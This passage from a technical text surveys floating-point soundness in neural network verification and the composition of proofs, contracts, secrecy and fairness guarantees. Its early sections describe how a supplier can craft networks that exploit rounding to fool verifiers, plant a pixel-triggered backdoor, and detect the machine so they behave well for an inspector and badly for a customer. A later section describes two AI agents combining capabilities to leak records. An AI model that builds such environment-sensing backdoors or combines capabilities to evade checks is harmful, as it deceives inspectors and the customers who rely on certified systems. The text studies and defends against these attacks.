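The certificate for the two-unit network proves that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 2.5, assuming the computer adds exactly. But computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and the 64-bit format keeps 53 (about sixteen).

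### Three numbers, two sums

Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. A controller that brakes when the sum exceeds 0.6 would brake in the first case but not in the second.

An error this small matters only very close to a decision boundary, but errors get much larger when big numbers cancel. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 changes nothing and the result is 0. A program that subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 2020 gets the correct result, 2020.

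Each unit in a network adds up many products, sometimes thousands. The order of addition depends on the software library and the processor, and on a graphics processor it can vary from one run to the next.

### Early attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the mixed-integer encoding. Their search had three steps:

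1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They had MIPVerify find the permitted variant of that image that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel to this variant until the running network got it wrong.

The third step works because rounding makes the outputs vary erratically under such tiny changes, even when no ReLU changes sign. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the same convolution (a layer that slides a small filter across the image) on CPUs and GPUs. Each had its own pattern of errors and needed its own search.

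*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified distance of unaltered test images, not only of images adjusted so that the proof barely succeeds.

Zombori and colleagues considered a supplier who designs the network to deceive the verifier. Their network has a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The deployed program adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds in a different order and gets 0, so it misses everything this unit switches on. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly reported "proved" every time.

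A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it across 50 layers, where a typical weight is about 2. MIPVerify still gave wrong results with all three solvers in at least 95% of cases. They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered when the top-left pixel, which is black in every image in the data set, is brighter than 0.05. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this particular attack, but they expected that others were possible.

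### Theoretical and practical soundness

The backdoor attack relies on a rounding error in the verifier, so more careful arithmetic there would prevent it, but Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is not enough in general. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed program, even on a machine whose results vary between runs.

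The two-unit network can illustrate the difference. Suppose a supplier adds a unit g that sums the constants 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and changes the output to

y = h₁ + h₂ + 1 − g.

In exact arithmetic g is 1, so the new terms cancel and y is still at most 2. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 is valid, and a checker that uses exact fractions will accept it. But the 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. A 32-bit program that adds the constants in the order listed gets g = 0, and for the input (1, 0) it returns 3.

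A verifier that tracks its own rounding errors can miss this. If it subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it never rounds, and its interval for g is the single point 1. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic also gets exactly 1, in any order.

The unit g thus detects its environment by outputting 0 on some machines and 1 on others. The test networks of Szász and colleagues likewise detect the order and precision of the arithmetic, and use this to activate planted behaviour, such as swapping two classes. This requires no special input, so the same network can behave well on the machine where an inspector tests it and badly on the customer's.

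Every verifier the team tested gave incorrect results on these networks. The team also proved that interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways of guaranteeing theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. They know of no sound verifier that is immune to their attack.

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness also takes far more computation. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, which helps explain why. Instead of checking every order, a verifier could allow for the worst error that any order can cause, which takes little computation but loosens every bound.

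### Outward rounding and exact encodings

A common precaution, used by PyRAT, is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation but, as the unit g shows, not necessarily for those in a program that adds in another order or at another precision.

Another approach models the rounding exactly by translating the network into C code and checking it with a general program verifier that supports floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 questions. In the basic setting, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly but got 121 wrong. Even a correct answer applies only to the order of additions in that C code.

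Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, which calculate with integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integer addition is exact unless a result is too large to store, so the order of the additions does not matter. Quantizing changes the function, so the proof has to be about the quantized network.

### A rounding allowance for Lipschitz certificates

The gap can be closed with less work for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast an output can change. Let m be the margin, the winning class's score minus another class's score. If m(x) > Lε for every other class, no input change of size ε can alter the answer. The verified certifier written in Dafny uses this test and does its own calculations in exact fractions.

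Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, first asked whether that certifier is conservative enough to account for the network's rounding. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples only to certificates for changes smaller than about 0.000002. An attack on the certified test images found no counterexamples for changes of the usual size, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

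Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But for 24 of those certified images, the attack now found a permitted change that altered the running network's classification. After a similar modification to a photo classifier, the attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

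A larger L would not help, because the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and adds separate allowances for rounding. The argument has three steps:

1. At any permitted input x′, the program's margin is at least the exact margin minus an allowance E_ball.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Lε.
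3. The exact margin at x is at least the program's margin at x, written m̂(x), minus an allowance E_ctr.

The certificate is therefore valid if m̂(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0.

The allowances come from a bound D on the distance between the rounded and exact values after each layer:

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

Here α_ℓ bounds how much layer ℓ can magnify the error it receives, and β_ℓ bounds the new error it adds. When a program adds n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. This bound holds for every order of additions, but it leaves aside numbers too close to zero for the format's full precision. For the unit g the bound is about 6, which covers the missing 1.

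The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to tighten the allowances.

| Data set | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
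| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the permitted change. The network's size does not explain the larger loss, since EMNIST-ByClass uses the same architecture and loses only 1.16 points.

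Each network needs a one-off calculation of at most a few minutes, after which certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The smallest network has 216,000 parameters, more than the largest in the benchmark for program verifiers. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances, and nothing on any network in 16-bit arithmetic.

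Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory's guarantees hold in practice only if the activations add no rounding error, as with ReLU, and the machine follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow's 32-bit code breaks one of these rules by replacing the tiniest numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a simple NumPy program instead. The theory also doesn't cover operations merged by a compiler or specialised graphics-processor code.

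These results suggest that rounding is a minor risk for ordinarily trained 32-bit networks at the usual distances, although a failed attack does not rule out counterexamples. The risk is serious for networks from an untrusted supplier, which are the main reason for wanting certificates.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The verification competition had the same problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so a tool could find a real violation on one machine that the organisers could not reproduce on theirs.

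One published set of scores allowed no tolerance, and the other accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 0.000001. The tolerance raised the number of results counted as wrong from 62 to 495, because newly accepted counterexamples contradicted other tools' proofs. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, accounted for 437 of the 495.

However, a tolerance can allow false counterexamples. The two-unit network's output y never exceeds 2, so the property y < 2.0000005 holds. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, only 0.0000005 short of a violation, so it would count as a counterexample under the 2025 tolerance.

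Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers calculated the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct. If the output only came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the counterexample went into a separate class, which earned full points but could not be used to penalise a tool that had reported "proved".

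This seems a sensible compromise for a contest because it makes the verdicts reproducible. As the organisers acknowledge, it does not settle borderline cases, since the reference program also rounds its results.

### Export, preprocessing and compiled kernels

Even with exact arithmetic, the verified network and the deployed one could differ. Engineers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX and give that file to the verifier, while the product may run the original or another conversion. George and colleagues list several ways for the versions to diverge:

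- Some exporters record the operations of a single run, so they can miss a branch that the run did not take.
- The meaning of an ONNX file depends on the version of the operator set it uses.
- The deployed program may scale or crop its inputs differently from the verified version.
- The two versions may treat the borders of an image differently, or one may still have settings meant only for training.

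Such mistakes often produce no error message. For example, a program might add ten class constants along the wrong axis of a ten-by-ten table of scores. The result has the right shape, but its numbers are wrong.

Kernels, the compiled routines that do the heavy calculations, can introduce further differences. One convolution kernel that Jia and Rinard tested uses Winograd's algorithm, which takes fewer steps but has larger rounding errors than the other kernels they tested. Kernels for attention, the central operation in transformers, may merge several steps and change their order.

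### TorchLean

One way to close this gap is to define the network inside a theorem prover and derive everything else from that definition. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell published an Isabelle formalisation of neural networks in 2023, with tools for importing trained networks and proving properties of them. TorchLean, a Lean framework by George and colleagues, also covers training networks, running them and bounding their outputs.

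TorchLean turns a network into a graph whose nodes are operations, such as "linear" or "ReLU". The same graph can use real numbers, intervals or 32-bit arithmetic. There are two versions of the 32-bit arithmetic. One calculates in real numbers and then rounds, which is convenient for proofs. The other, IEEE32Exec, reproduces the 32-bit standard bit by bit and can be run.

Several links between these kinds of arithmetic have been proved in Lean. The basic interval method always encloses the exact output. For the core arithmetic operations, IEEE32Exec agrees with the rounding version as long as no result overflows or is undefined. Other lemmas show how rounding errors add up across a whole graph. Another proof shows that TorchLean computes derivatives correctly if the rule for each operation is correct.

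These proofs do not cover the fast code. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its logic, and the GPU kernels are ordinary compiled code. TorchLean links each kernel to an operation in the graph and records the assumption that the two agree under stated conditions, such as the order of additions, so users can see what they have to trust. Where developers have only tested this agreement, it remains an assumption.

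Some of the reported results rely on these unproved parts. Of 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers, the Lean code proved none with intervals and six with linear bounds, while an external program running α-CROWN found bounds good enough for 13. Even the Lean runs used built-in floating-point numbers, and a Python script had converted the network and specification files, so the arithmetic and the conversion were still in the trusted base.

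IEEE32Exec would remove the assumption about arithmetic, but it is very slow. In an experiment with a small neural controller, one training stage took about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

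## When proofs about parts combine into a proof about the whole

TorchLean attaches to each fast kernel a statement of what the kernel must compute, so a proof about the network can use that statement without examining the kernel's code. Engineers would like to work this way at every scale, by proving properties of each layer, network or controller separately and then combining the results. The combined result sometimes follows from simple logic, but the whole can also fail even when every part has a correct proof.

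### Two parts in series

Suppose f maps every point of a set A into a set B, g maps every point of a set B′ into a set C, and B lies inside B′. Then running f and then g maps every point of A into C. The proof takes two lines:

Take any x in A. Then f(x) is in B, and therefore in B′.

Since g maps B′ into C, g(f(x)) is in C.

Applying the rule repeatedly covers a chain of any length, which is why bounding a network layer by layer is sound. The rule also doesn't depend on the method behind each proof, so one part can be a network that a verifier checked by branch and bound, and the next a formula that an engineer worked out by hand.

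Only the condition that B lies inside B′ links the two proofs. If the first proof allows speeds up to 30 metres per second and the second covers only speeds up to 25, the two together prove nothing about the whole.

### What the interface can lose

Let f(x) = (x, x) for x between 0 and 1, and let g(a, b) = a − b, so g(f(x)) is always 0. Suppose the proof about f bounds its output (a, b) with a box, which sets separate limits for a and b. The smallest such box is 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, and on that box g takes every value from −1 to 1. The series rule therefore gives only −1 ≤ g(f(x)) ≤ 1. If the description also records that a = b, the proof about g gives exactly 0.

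The box is the smallest one that contains f's outputs, and [−1, 1] is the exact range of g on that box. All of the lost precision comes from using a box to describe f's outputs, so a better verifier for either part would not help.

Cutting the two-unit network between the hidden layer and the final addition causes the same loss. Even the tightest box for h₁ and h₂ gives only the interval bound, y ≤ 4. Also recording h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would fix this, but that inequality is already the bound on y. The proof about the first part would then have to establish the whole theorem, so the cut would save no work.

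### Contracts, refinement and composition

For larger systems, engineers write the descriptions as contracts. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) give the usual set-based definitions in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*. A behaviour assigns each variable in the system a value or, if the system runs over time, a history of values. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A contains the behaviours that satisfy the assumption and G those that satisfy the guarantee. A component meets the contract if all of its behaviours that are in A are also in G.

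The component may do anything outside A, so replacing G with G ∪ (M ∖ A), which adds every behaviour that violates the assumption, does not change which components meet the contract. A contract in this form is called saturated, and the next two definitions apply to saturated contracts.

A contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so a component that meets it can replace one built for the original contract. For example, a braking controller proved for gaps up to 200 metres can be used in a car whose design calls for gaps up to 100 metres.

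The composition of two contracts is the contract (A, G) with

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M ∖ G).

The formula for G requires both parts to meet their guarantees. The formula for A adds M ∖ G to A₁ ∩ A₂, so the outside world only has to satisfy the assumptions that the parts' own guarantees don't already settle. A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would make it responsible for both assumptions, even though in a series f supplies what g assumes. If x is in A and both guarantees hold, then f's output is in B and so in B′, which satisfies g's assumption. The composed contract then refines one that assumes only that x is in A and guarantees an output in C, which is the series rule.

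The formulas still mention the variables that connect the parts, which a user of the finished system never sees. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives a way to remove them from contracts about behaviour over time. In its example of automated emergency braking, a supervisor turns the distance d to an obstacle into a speed command u, and one second later the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 metres per second of u. The method removes u by replacing a guarantee with the statement that it holds for some value of u, and an assumption with the statement that it holds for every value of u. The exact result may not fit the paper's contract format, so the tool computes a safe approximation, with an assumption that may be stronger than necessary and a guarantee that may be weaker.

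They also compute the reverse operation, called the quotient, which derives a missing part's contract from the contracts of the whole and the other parts. Suppose the car must have at least one metre left after the next second, so its speed may be at most d − 1. The vehicle can exceed the commanded speed u by 0.5, so it is enough for the supervisor to keep u ≤ d − 1.5.

### Cutting a network into pieces

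Contracts inside a network are useful because verifiers run out of memory on deep networks. On a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT handled photo classifiers of up to nine residual blocks (groups of about three layers) but ran out of memory on every property of the deeper ones. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that addresses this by cutting the network into pieces, having an existing verifier check each piece, and joining the results with the series rule.

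CoVeNN prefers to cut between layers, because existing verifiers can handle the resulting pieces, and at places where few values cross. It also prefers late cuts to early ones, which makes the contracts more precise, and makes each piece as large as the verifier can manage. Each contract is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every value that crosses the cut. The tool finds the limits in four steps:

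1. The verifier computes limits that certainly hold. They are usually too wide for the last piece's proof to succeed.
2. A search over sample inputs finds how low and how high each value gets. These limits are usually too narrow, because the search misses some extremes.
3. For the values with the widest ranges, CoVeNN proposes limits somewhere in between and asks the verifier to prove them.
4. If a proof fails, CoVeNN loosens the limit to what the verifier did manage to prove.

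The last step works because a verifier that fails to prove a proposed limit can still prove a weaker one. Suppose the proposed limit is h ≥ −3 and the verifier can show only that h + 3 ≥ −1. It has then proved h ≥ −4, which becomes the new limit. In Duong and colleagues' small example, two values pass from the first piece of the network to the second. The safe limits are ±5 and ±10, and the sampled values stay within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN proposes ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove these limits, but it does prove ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second piece.

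The experiments covered seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, allowing an hour per property and up to four rounds of tightening. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The table shows how many properties were proved with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | Pieces | Uncut | Cut, first limits only | Cut, limits tightened |
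|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

α,β-CROWN proved 11 of the 140 properties on its own and 59 inside CoVeNN. Duong and colleagues suspect that it did worse than NeuralSAT because several of its optimisations do not support a type of layer that the autoencoders use.

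Cutting the network mainly saves memory. On the smallest classifier, CoVeNN made no cut and proved no more than NeuralSAT alone. Cutting also adds some time on problems the verifier could have finished without it, and the tightening hit the time limit on 15 of the deep autoencoder's 20 properties. But moving the uncut problems that had run out of graphics memory to the main processor was worse, because those runs either crashed or took more than half an hour to compute bounds once.

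CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown". If the last piece fails at some point in the box, that point may not be a counterexample, because it's possible that no image produces it. More rounds of tightening do not always help. If CoVeNN cut the two-unit network, it could never prove y ≤ 2.5, because the best possible box gives y ≤ 4. A single false "proved" from the underlying verifier also invalidates the conclusion about the whole network.

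### Reusing a proof for the next question

A verifier can reuse a proof about the last layers of a network. Suppose it has shown that every point in some box at layer k leads to the right class, and has stored that box as a template. For a new question about the same image, it bounds the output of the first k layers and checks whether those bounds lie inside the template. If they do, the proof is complete by the series rule.

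This is attractive when there are many questions to answer about one image. For example, an attacker who may change any three pixels of a 28 × 28 image by any amount has about 80 million sets of pixels to choose from. If a fraction ρ of the questions match a template after layer k of L, reuse saves roughly ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of making and searching the templates. With seven layers, a template after the third, and a match rate of 80%, the saving is at most 46%.

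Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when proof sharing saves work. A template has to be wide enough to contain the boxes of many questions but narrow enough for its proof to succeed, and these aims conflict when the questions differ too much. If a ReLU is unstable in one question's box, meaning that its input can have either sign, it is also unstable in any template that contains the box. A template that covers many questions therefore has all of their unstable ReLUs, and its bounds may become too loose to prove anything. Templates match more often in later layers, but a match there skips less work.

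Das and colleagues' main experiment used 750,000 questions per network, based on ten images. For comparison, they used a fixed rule based on earlier work, with one template at layers 2 and 3. This rule made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks, but slowed it to 0.86 times the normal speed on others because almost nothing matched. Their own method, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image and then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. On one digit classifier with adversarial training, FastCert raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7% and the speed from 0.91 to 1.17 times normal. On a photo classifier with ordinary training, no question matched under either method.

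On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed rule. This kind of reuse is useful, but it won't make much larger networks verifiable.

### Parts that depend on each other

In a series, information flows one way, but parts can also form a loop. Suppose one part sets x = y and another sets y = x. Each part guarantees that its output is 0 if its input is 0, so each guarantee supplies exactly what the other part assumes. This shows that x = y = 0 is a possible solution, but not that it is the only one, because x = y = 1 also satisfies both equations. In that solution both assumptions are false, so both parts meet their contracts trivially.

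Loops like this are common because, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications*, each component is part of the other components' environments. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), they show how time can make the circular argument valid. One process repeatedly copies d into c, another repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. This time they do stay at 0, because the starting value and the delay in copying make the circular argument an induction over time. Both are 0 at the start, and if both are 0 after n steps, the next step can only copy a 0.

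If a contract requires a component to keep its guarantee only when its assumption holds for the whole run, the component can break the guarantee first and still satisfy the contract because the assumption fails later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. The first component to break its guarantee then always violates its contract, because its assumption held at every earlier step.

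The same two processes show why this does not work for "eventually". We now replace "c is always 0" with "c is eventually 1", and do the same for d. The first process copies d to c, so if d is eventually 1, c will be too. The second process does the same with the variables swapped. Both contracts hold, yet both variables stay at 0 forever. There is no step at which a variable first failed to become 1, so an induction has no first violation to rule out. Properties that can fail only at a definite moment are called safety properties, and "eventually" properties are the standard examples of liveness properties.

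Liveness assumptions are also easy to get slightly wrong. The study that Narter and colleagues adapted for their braking example assumed that the urgent and milder warnings each switch off again and again. The warnings could then alternate forever with one always on, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that, again and again, both warnings are off at the same time.

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules for combining proofs, including some that people had used successfully on large systems, cannot prove certain true statements about a system of two parts. The unprovable statements are typically liveness properties.

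Some contracts have no one-step margin, because each part makes assumptions about its neighbours' entire histories. Kanno and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for these contracts to ensure that the whole system meets its specification. Every part's guarantee must imply what its neighbours assume, and there must be no cycle in the graph that has an arrow from part D to part C whenever D can violate what C assumes about it.

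An engineer can remove a cycle by treating the parts in it as a single part, but that part is harder to design or verify. Grouping parts can also create cycles. Suppose the only arrows run from part 1 to part 2 and from part 3 to part 4. If an engineer groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, each group can violate the other's assumptions.

Proofs by induction over time can also be split up. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Invariants can be very hard to find for complicated systems. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) divide the system into components, give each a contract, and look for a separate invariant that proves each contract. Together, these invariants form an invariant of the whole system. They used this method on an industrial database protocol from MongoDB that was beyond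 existing automatic tools, although their own search needed some human help. The method lets components share actions, such as committing a transaction, but not variables.

### Secrets that leak only in combination

So far, a single run has been enough to show whether a property holds or fails in that run. Secrecy is different. Let s be a secret bit and r a random bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One part outputs s XOR r, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Another part outputs r. Whatever the secret is, each output on its own is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so neither reveals anything. But anyone who sees both can compute

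(s XOR r) XOR r = s.

No single run violates secrecy by itself. The output pair 1 and 0 reveals that s is 1 because the pair can occur when s is 1 but not when s is 0, which we can see only by comparing runs.

A property of single runs carries over from a part to the whole because, when the whole system runs, each part still behaves as it could have alone, within its assumptions. Anything true of all the part's runs is therefore true of these too. A secrecy proof about one part, however, concerns an observer who sees only that part's output, and combining the parts gives the observer more to compare.

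Properties that compare two runs can still compose. For example, the series rule works for global robustness as long as the contracts describe pairs of inputs. If f maps inputs within ε of each other to outputs within δ, and g maps inputs within δ to outputs within η, then g after f maps inputs within ε to outputs within η. Bounds on numerical error pass along a chain in much the same way. In the XOR example, the two secrecy statements leave out the relation between the outputs, just as the box left out a = b. That omission only weakened the box's bound, which was still true, but it makes the conclusion about secrecy false.

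The leak also depends on both parts using the same r. If each drew its own random bit, seeing both outputs would reveal nothing.

Real processors have leaks of this kind. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and runs ahead. It undoes the work after a wrong guess, but traces remain in the cache, where an attacker can detect them. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that leaks a secret only if the processor makes two wrong guesses together, one about a branch and one about whether a read depends on an earlier write. An analysis of either mechanism alone finds no leak. The paper's tool, Spectector, combines the models of the two mechanisms and then compares runs in the combined model. A program that is secure in the combined model is also secure under each mechanism alone, but the converse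 does not hold.

Security protocols can interfere too. Two protocols may each be secure under certain assumptions, such as that a key stays secret. When they run side by side, an attacker may be able to pass off a message from one as a message from the other, and preventing this can require further assumptions. In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) work out when it does. For each attack, they list the assumptions that would each be enough to stop it. They call an attack minimal if its list does not contain another attack's shorter list. If all attacks on the separate protocols still work on the combination, the combination needs no extra assumptions exactly when the list for each of its minimal attacks contains the full list for some minimal attack on one of the protocols. In their examples, two pairs of protocols met this condition and one did not. They conjecture, but have not proved,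 that no extra assumptions are needed if neither protocol creates or opens the other's encrypted messages.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Fairness is often defined by comparison as well. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mostly uses individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of a good outcome. For two people u and v, the difference between their chances, |p_u − p_v|, must be at most D(u, v), a measure of how much they differ in ways that matter for the task.

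Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. A job advertiser and a seller of household goods each decide at random whether to bid for a visitor, and the seller wins if both bid. Two visitors, u and v, are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The seller bids for u with probability 0.8 and for v with probability 0.2, which is fair for household goods if u is much more likely to buy them. A visitor sees the job advertisement only if the seller does not bid, so the chances are

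(1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 for u and (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4 for v.

Both advertisers are fair, but v is four times as likely as u to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair together under every tie-breaking rule. They also cite observations of real job ads that were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same people.

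Their remedy is to first choose a task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then run only that task's classifier. If each advertiser gets the slot half the time, both visitors see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the slot is empty more often. For u, the chance that an advertisement appears falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

Repeated decisions can also magnify a permitted difference. Suppose one student has a 10% chance at each of ten colleges, another has a 20% chance, and this difference is fair. If the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of getting into at least one are about 65% and 89%, a gap of 24 percentage points. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the outcome that matters is a place at a particular college or at any college. Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair parts can make a fair whole, so testing the parts alone does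 not show whether the whole is fair.

### Combined capabilities

Parts that each satisfy a property of single runs can also violate it when combined. Suppose one AI agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send email but cannot access the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can if they work together. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind about capabilities that become available only when several others are present together.

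Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. The same effect appears in older work on logic programming and concurrent systems, and security researchers have studied it for decades as a way for attackers to gain extra privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI agents and to provide algorithms for checking a given set of them. Of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such steps are common, but the figure does not measure how many are dangerous.

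The paper concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully people design them. That is right if each agent's check ignores the other agents, but too strong as a claim about contracts. The first agent's contract would have to include the assumption that nobody sends its output outside the company. An engineer who compared this assumption with what the second agent can do would see the conflict before running either agent.

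Given a complete list of which capabilities enable which others, a program can quickly compute everything that a group of agents could reach. Knowing what to put on the list is harder, and if the list omits a combination, the check passes anyway.

### What to check before combining proofs

- The interface matches. Everything that one part can output lies in the set that the next part's proof covers, with the same units, scaling and order of values. This inclusion needs its own proof.
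- The proofs use the same model of the environment, including the arithmetic. A proof about exact real numbers does not connect to a program that rounds unless the contract between them leaves room for the rounding error. An agent proved safe on its own needs a new check when another agent joins it.
- There is no unjustified circularity. Either the dependencies form no cycle, or every cycle has a delay and a starting condition and the argument uses only safety properties. An "eventually" property in a cycle needs a separate reason why something will happen.
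- The parts share no undeclared state. Memory, random numbers, encryption keys and a single advertising slot all count.
- The property is of the right kind. If it concerns single runs, ordinary contracts are enough. If it compares runs, as secrecy and fairness do, the contracts must describe how the parts' outputs vary together, or someone has to check the property on the combined system.

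## How errors and failure probabilities add up across parts

The contracts in the last section either held or failed, but many useful guarantees are weaker. For example, a compressed layer's output may stay within 0.001 of the original's, or a sensor may be accurate in 99% of tests. Such guarantees can also be combined, but small errors can grow as they pass through a system, and probabilities depend on the situations in which the system is used.

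### Swapping one part at a time

Suppose a system runs the parts f₁, f₂, …, f_n in order. An engineer replaces each f_i with a cheaper part g_i whose output differs from that of f_i by at most ε_i on any input. Each original part has a Lipschitz constant L_i, so it magnifies the difference between two inputs by at most L_i. The outputs of the old and new systems then differ by at most

ε₁L₂L₃⋯L_n + ε₂L₃⋯L_n + … + ε_{n−1}L_n + ε_n.

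To prove this, swap the parts one at a time, starting at the front:

1. When the turn of part i comes, every part before it is already a replacement and every part after it is still an original.
2. Swapping part i does not affect its input, so its output changes by at most ε_i.
3. The later parts magnify that change by at most L_{i+1}⋯L_n, so the final output changes by at most ε_i L_{i+1}⋯L_n.
4. After n swaps the new system is complete, and the total change is at most the sum of the changes from each swap.

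The table gives the bound for 22 parts with ε = 0.001.

| L of every part | Bound on the final difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.022 |
| 1.1 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 4,194 |

For L = 2 the sum is 0.001 × (2²² − 1), or about 4,194, a bound that is useful only if the outputs are in the millions. No smaller bound is possible without knowing more about the parts, because the outputs differ by exactly this amount when every original part doubles its input and every replacement doubles its input and adds 0.001.

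Murray's allowance for rounding is a bound of this kind, where the rounded layer replaces the original. It holds for every permitted input because it is calculated from the weights and the number format rather than from test results.

### Why the product is usually too large

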